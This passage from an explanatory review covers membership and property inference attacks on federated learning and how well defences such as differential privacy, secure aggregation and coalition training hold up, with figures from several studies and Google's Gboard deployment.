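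Their other criteria are harder to meet. An attack must work, with reasonable resources, on a model that isn't overfitted and is accurate enough for real use. At least 95% of the attack's "member" predictions must also be correct when only 10% of the candidates are members. None of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset that they reviewed met all of these conditions.

Nasr and colleagues' attack would probably fail too. If the passive server's 79.2% accuracy on DenseNet applies equally to members and non-members, then in a set of 100 members and 900 non-members, it would correctly flag about 79 members and wrongly flag about 187 non-members. Only about 30% of the flagged records would be members. A stricter threshold might raise that share, but we can't tell by how much from average accuracy alone.

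Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership rarely reveals anything sensitive. They reason that membership is no secret if a dataset covers a whole population, and that otherwise the person in it might be someone else with similar details. This argument is more convincing when the attacker knows only a person's age and postcode than when the attacker has their detailed medical record. The researchers accept that merely being in the data of an addiction clinic, for example, can be sensitive.

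### What average accuracy hides

An attack can be accurate on average without being certain about any member. AlexNet misclassified 56% of new images but only 1% of its training images, so an image it gets wrong is almost certainly a non-member. Correct classification is weaker evidence of membership, because on a balanced set only 69% of the correctly classified images would be members. The crude rule's 77.5% accuracy therefore comes largely from recognising non-members, which is little use to someone trying to prove that a patient's record was in the data.

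Carlini and colleagues, including Milad Nasr, found the same pattern in an example attack that used only the loss and was 60% accurate. It was unreliable when it rated records as likely members, but the 1% of records it rated least likely to be members were all non-members.

Newer work on federated learning therefore reports how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a passive server compares participants with each other. In each round, the server measures how closely each participant's update matches the direction that training on the target record would produce. Since the participants' data don't overlap, most of the updates come from participants who don't have the record, and the server uses these as a baseline. It measures how far the target participant's update stands out from the rest and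 averages the result over all rounds. The server doesn't need to know any of the training records.

With ten participants training AlexNet on CIFAR100, FedMIA found 67% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. At the same false-positive rate, an attack that used only the gradient's size found 0.14%, barely more than chance. The comparison didn't include Nasr and colleagues' full attack, but the result suggests that a small gradient is weak evidence of membership by itself. On a set of skin-disease photos, a method that tracks the loss over time had a higher AUC than FedMIA (0.94 against 0.87), but it found only 23% of members at the low false-positive rate, while FedMIA found 62%.

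At the rates Zhu and colleagues report for CIFAR100, almost 99% of the records labeled "member" would be members, even if only one candidate in ten were. That would satisfy Jebreel and colleagues' test of reliability, but the experiment might exceed their limit on overfitting because each participant had at most 10,000 images. The attack was much weaker against an image generator, finding only 4.5% of members.

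## Which defences stop these attacks, and what they cost

Melis and colleagues tested four defences against their own attacks. Three were simple adjustments to training, and none of them worked well. The fourth, participant-level differential privacy, limits both membership inference and property inference in theory, but their model learned nothing when they used it.

### Sharing less

One defence is for participants to send only part of each gradient, as Shokri and Shmatikov suggested in 2015. Melis and colleagues tested this with two participants on the student reviews. The table shows the property attack's AUC.

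| What the attacker infers | 10% of gradient shared | 50% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the author is from the Antwerp region | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Author's gender | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Whether the review is truthful | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The attack probably still works because a property affects many gradient entries at once, so a tenth of them is enough to detect it.

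Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, made the attack more effective. The attacker's AUC for inferring the author's region rose from 0.94 at a dropout rate of 10% to 0.99 at 90%, while the joint model became slightly less accurate. Melis and colleagues think dropout forces the remaining features to be more informative and makes the participants' updates differ more.

Melis et al. also tried restricting the vocabulary to weaken the membership test that uses the embedding layer to identify words or places. Cutting the FourSquare vocabulary from the 30,000 most common locations to 3,000 lowered the test's precision from 0.91 to 0.65, but it also lowered the joint model's AUC from 0.64 to 0.51, about the level of random guessing. The model's performance fell less on the student reviews, where cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered its AUC from 0.91 to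 0.84 and the test's precision from 0.94 to 0.82.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any result the attacker gets to see, such as the finished model. Epsilon (ε) sets that limit, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, often 0.00001. Training usually meets this condition by clipping each record's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise.

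An attacker's guess depends only on what the attacker sees, so the same limit applies to the guess. If we ignore δ, an attack can flag members at most e^ε times as often as it flags non-members. For example, if ε is 1 and the attack wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand, it can find at most 0.27% of the members. The attack's accuracy can be at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible attack accuracy |
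|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% |
| 5.8 | 330 | 99.7% |
| 8.6 | 5,400 | 99.98% |

At the bottom of the table, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall well short of the cap, because it allows for an attacker who knows every other record and targets the most exposed one. But where the guarantee is this weak, the evidence for the protection comes from testing, and a better attack could overturn it.

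Record-level differential privacy does little against property inference. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Bob's album contains 100 photos of Alice. Removing one photo changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. This limit multiplies with each photo removed, so removing all 100 can change the probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. The guarantee can therefore hide whether Bob used a particular photo without hiding that Alice is in his album.

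Participant-level differential privacy uses the same formula, but D and D′ differ by one participant's entire dataset. The guarantee covers all of Bob's photos at once, so it limits both attacks.

### Why hiding a whole participant takes a crowd

To provide this guarantee, the server clips each participant's update to a fixed maximum length, sums the updates and adds enough noise to mask any one of them. It then divides the total by the number of participants, which also shrinks the noise.

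In a model with a million parameters, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter of the summed updates produces noise with a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. If each update is clipped to length 1, the average update can't be longer than 1. With 30 participants, the noise in that average has a length of about 33. With 100,000 participants, the noise shrinks to 0.01. Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but every extra round also weakens the privacy guarantee.

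Melis and colleagues tried this method on their gender classifier with up to 30 participants, and the model never converged. They concluded that the method needs at least thousands of participants to give reasonable accuracy.

### Both attacks against both guarantees

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro ran both 2019 attacks against both guarantees in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. For record-level privacy, each participant added noise during its own training. For participant-level privacy, the server added the noise. Participants must trust the server to do this, so here the researchers tested only attacks by other participants.

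The membership tests had four participants, as in Nasr et al. The active server attack combined isolation of the target with gradient ascent.

| Dataset and protection | Model accuracy | Server, passive | Server, active | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, none | 82% | 84% | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR100, record-level, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
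| CIFAR100, participant-level, ε = 5.8 | 69% | – | – | 58% | 52% |
| Shopping, none | 84% | 71% | 82% | 65% | 68% |
| Shopping, record-level, ε = 8.6 | 65% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| Shopping, participant-level, ε = 5.8 | 70% | – | – | 53% | 55% |
| Texas hospitals, none | 56% | 65% | 71% | 62% | 66% |
| Texas hospitals, record-level, ε = 8.6 | 48% | 55% | 59% | 56% | 58% |
| Texas hospitals, participant-level, ε = 5.8 | 45% | – | – | 54% | 52% |

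On CIFAR100, record-level noise cut the accuracy of the strongest server attack from 91% to 53%. But the passive attack still reached 58%, and a server would use whichever attack works better. With the same defence, the better attack reached 62% on the shopping data and 59% on the hospital data. These results are still a large improvement, and much better than the formula guarantees at these values of ε. Clipping without noise only lowered the accuracy of a passive participant's attack on CIFAR100 from 73% to 72%.

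In Naseri and colleagues' own tests, record-level noise raised the model's error rate from 18% to 32% on CIFAR100 and from 16% to 35% on the shopping data. These figures make it hard to accept their claim that this protection "does not necessarily come with a high cost on utility". A participant would also want to know whether the noisy joint model still beats one the participant could train alone. The loss of accuracy on new images is uncertain too, because the CIFAR100 network was AlexNet, which scored only 44% on new images in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The 82% accuracy reported without noise therefore probably measures something else.

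Neither guarantee stopped property inference. Naseri and colleagues trained a joint model to classify gender from photos of faces while an attacker tried to infer race. With ten participants, participant-level noise at ε = 8.1 lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.87 to 0.85, while the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 83%. At ε = 4.7, accuracy fell to 57% on this task, which has two possible answers. Unlike Melis and colleagues, they got the model to converge, but only with too little noise to stop the attack.

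Adding participants weakened the attack far more than adding noise did. Without any defence, the attack's AUC fell from 0.97 with five participants to 0.70 with twenty and 0.48 with thirty, which is no better than chance.

### Outsiders attack models trained on DNA

Researchers who test their own defences may not try the best attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, invited the public to attack models trained on genetic data. In one task, four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The participants added record-level noise with ε = 200 or ε = 10, or no noise. Each attacker played a server colluding with one participant and had to work out which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Random guesses would have been right about 26% of the time.

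In April 2026, one entrant, de Carvalho Bertoli, analysed the results in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. The paper describes an attack that combined seven simple classifiers with the model's loss and beat all other entries except at ε = 10. The last column below comes from a separate simulation of federated training, in which guessing would score about 25%.

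| Protection | Records assigned correctly | One participant's members found, with at most 1% of non-members flagged | Accuracy of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 46% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 31% | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 0% | 16–47% |

The formula gives no useful guarantee at ε = 200, but the attack still became weaker. The noise may not be the only reason, because the unprotected models also used a different optimiser and normalised their layers differently. The middle column is based on only 13 members, so each one the attack finds adds almost eight percentage points.

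NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) gives a less encouraging account of the same event. The most successful membership attacks did about equally well at ε = 10, at ε = 200 and without protection, and the best attack on the most vulnerable participant's model had an 80% success rate. Membership attacks could succeed even against models too noisy to do their task. The two accounts may differ because de Carvalho Bertoli followed one attack across all participants, while NIST looked at the best attacks. Noise did not produce a model that was both useful and reliably protected in either account.

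Property inference was less successful at this event. Entrants tried to tell whether the dog DNA used to compute a gradient included a hound's, and did little better than random guessing.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server without leaving any noise in the sum. Suppose hospital A's gradient is 2 and hospital B's is −4. The hospitals agree on a secret random number, say 17, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 19 and −21, neither of which reveals anything by itself, and adds them to get the correct sum of −2.

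Hospital A can still subtract its own gradient to find B's, so secure aggregation gives no extra protection against other participants. It mainly limits the server to what a participant can see. A dishonest server can still send one participant a different version of the model, but it can't read that participant's reply separately.

Attacks by participants give a rough idea of how much a sum still leaks. In Naseri and colleagues' undefended runs on CIFAR100, a passive attacker was 84% accurate as the server and 73% accurate as a participant. On the hospital data, the figures were 65% and 62%. The participant also had the easier task, since it didn't have to identify the record's owner. Melis and colleagues' property attack also worked on some sums and averaged models, and Kerkouche and colleagues' attack can sometimes trace a record to its owner from sums alone.

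Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the updates, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from that sum. The two methods work well together. If each participant adds a small share of the noise before masking its update, the server never sees the exact sum.

### Participants that defend themselves together

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which participants with sensitive data form a coalition. In each round, every member trains on only some of the classes, chosen so that the coalition covers all of them. This gives the model fewer chances to memorise any one record. Members later bring back the records that help the model most, while training it to be less confident about them. They also add noise to the last layers of their models, and this noise cancels out when the server averages the models.

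In the main test, ten participants trained on CIFAR100 and five of them formed a coalition. The average AUC of seven membership attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.53. (The paper gives 0.51, which doesn't match its figures for the individual attacks.) The model's accuracy fell only from 46% to 43%.

When all ten participants defended themselves, the coalition method lowered accuracy by four points. One attack that tracks the model over time found 0.6% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. Record-level noise lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the same attack still found 47% of members. By the formula above, an ε below about 6 would have made that impossible, so the privacy guarantee in this comparison must have been weak.

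The coalition method has no formal guarantee, and its members must trust one another to follow the rules. Bai and colleagues tested it against seven attacks, including the one by Zhu and colleagues but neither of the 2019 attacks. They didn't test property inference, and their method probably wouldn't do much against it, because an update computed from fewer photos of Alice still depends on Alice.

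### A phone keyboard and a group of hospitals

Participant-level privacy needs many participants, and Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has them. Naseri and colleagues suggest that systems like it are likely to have thousands if not millions. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates Gboard's first use of federated learning to 2017 and its first formal privacy guarantee to 2022. The first model with a guarantee predicted the next word for Spanish-language users, according to Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

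*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy by May 2023. All the neural networks that predicted the next word had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google planned to require one for every future neural language model in the keyboard. Training the models on public text first helped keep them accurate.

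Xu and colleagues state the strength of the guarantee as ρ, a related measure, with values between 0.2 and 2. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻⁵, the value Naseri and colleagues used, this gives an ε between about 3.2 and 11.6. With a stricter δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the range is 4.5 to 15.6. Some of these models therefore have a weaker guarantee than the ε = 8.1 that failed to stop property inference among ten participants. But each Gboard user's update is also summed with those of many more users, and that attack failed with thirty participants even without noise.

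The guarantee limits what someone can learn from the model, but the server may see more. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, so users of the others had to trust Google's server with their individual updates. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected secure hardware to play a larger role in future. In *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (2024), Sun and Sun described a system that finds new words people type and uses hardware whose processing outsiders can verify.

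This approach wouldn't work for a group of four hospitals, because the same guarantee would make the noise in their average 25,000 times as large as with 100,000 phones. Secure aggregation would hide each hospital's update from the server, but any three hospitals could pool what they know and work out the fourth's update.

Record-level noise suits hospitals better, because the people who most need protection are the patients. If each patient has one record, the guarantee covers that patient completely, and if some have several, the hospital can clip all of a patient's records together. The loss of accuracy then depends on how many patients each hospital has. With the 67,330 discharge records in the Texas data split among four participants, the model lost eight points of accuracy at ε = 8.6. Accuracy is much harder to preserve in genetic research. NIST notes that a hospital system may have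 only 50 or 100 patients with a given condition and millions of columns on each, and recommends finding ways to shrink the data before training.

Noise that protects individual records doesn't hide facts about a hospital's patients as a group. If those facts are sensitive, the hospital has to choose partners it trusts or keep its data out of the joint model.
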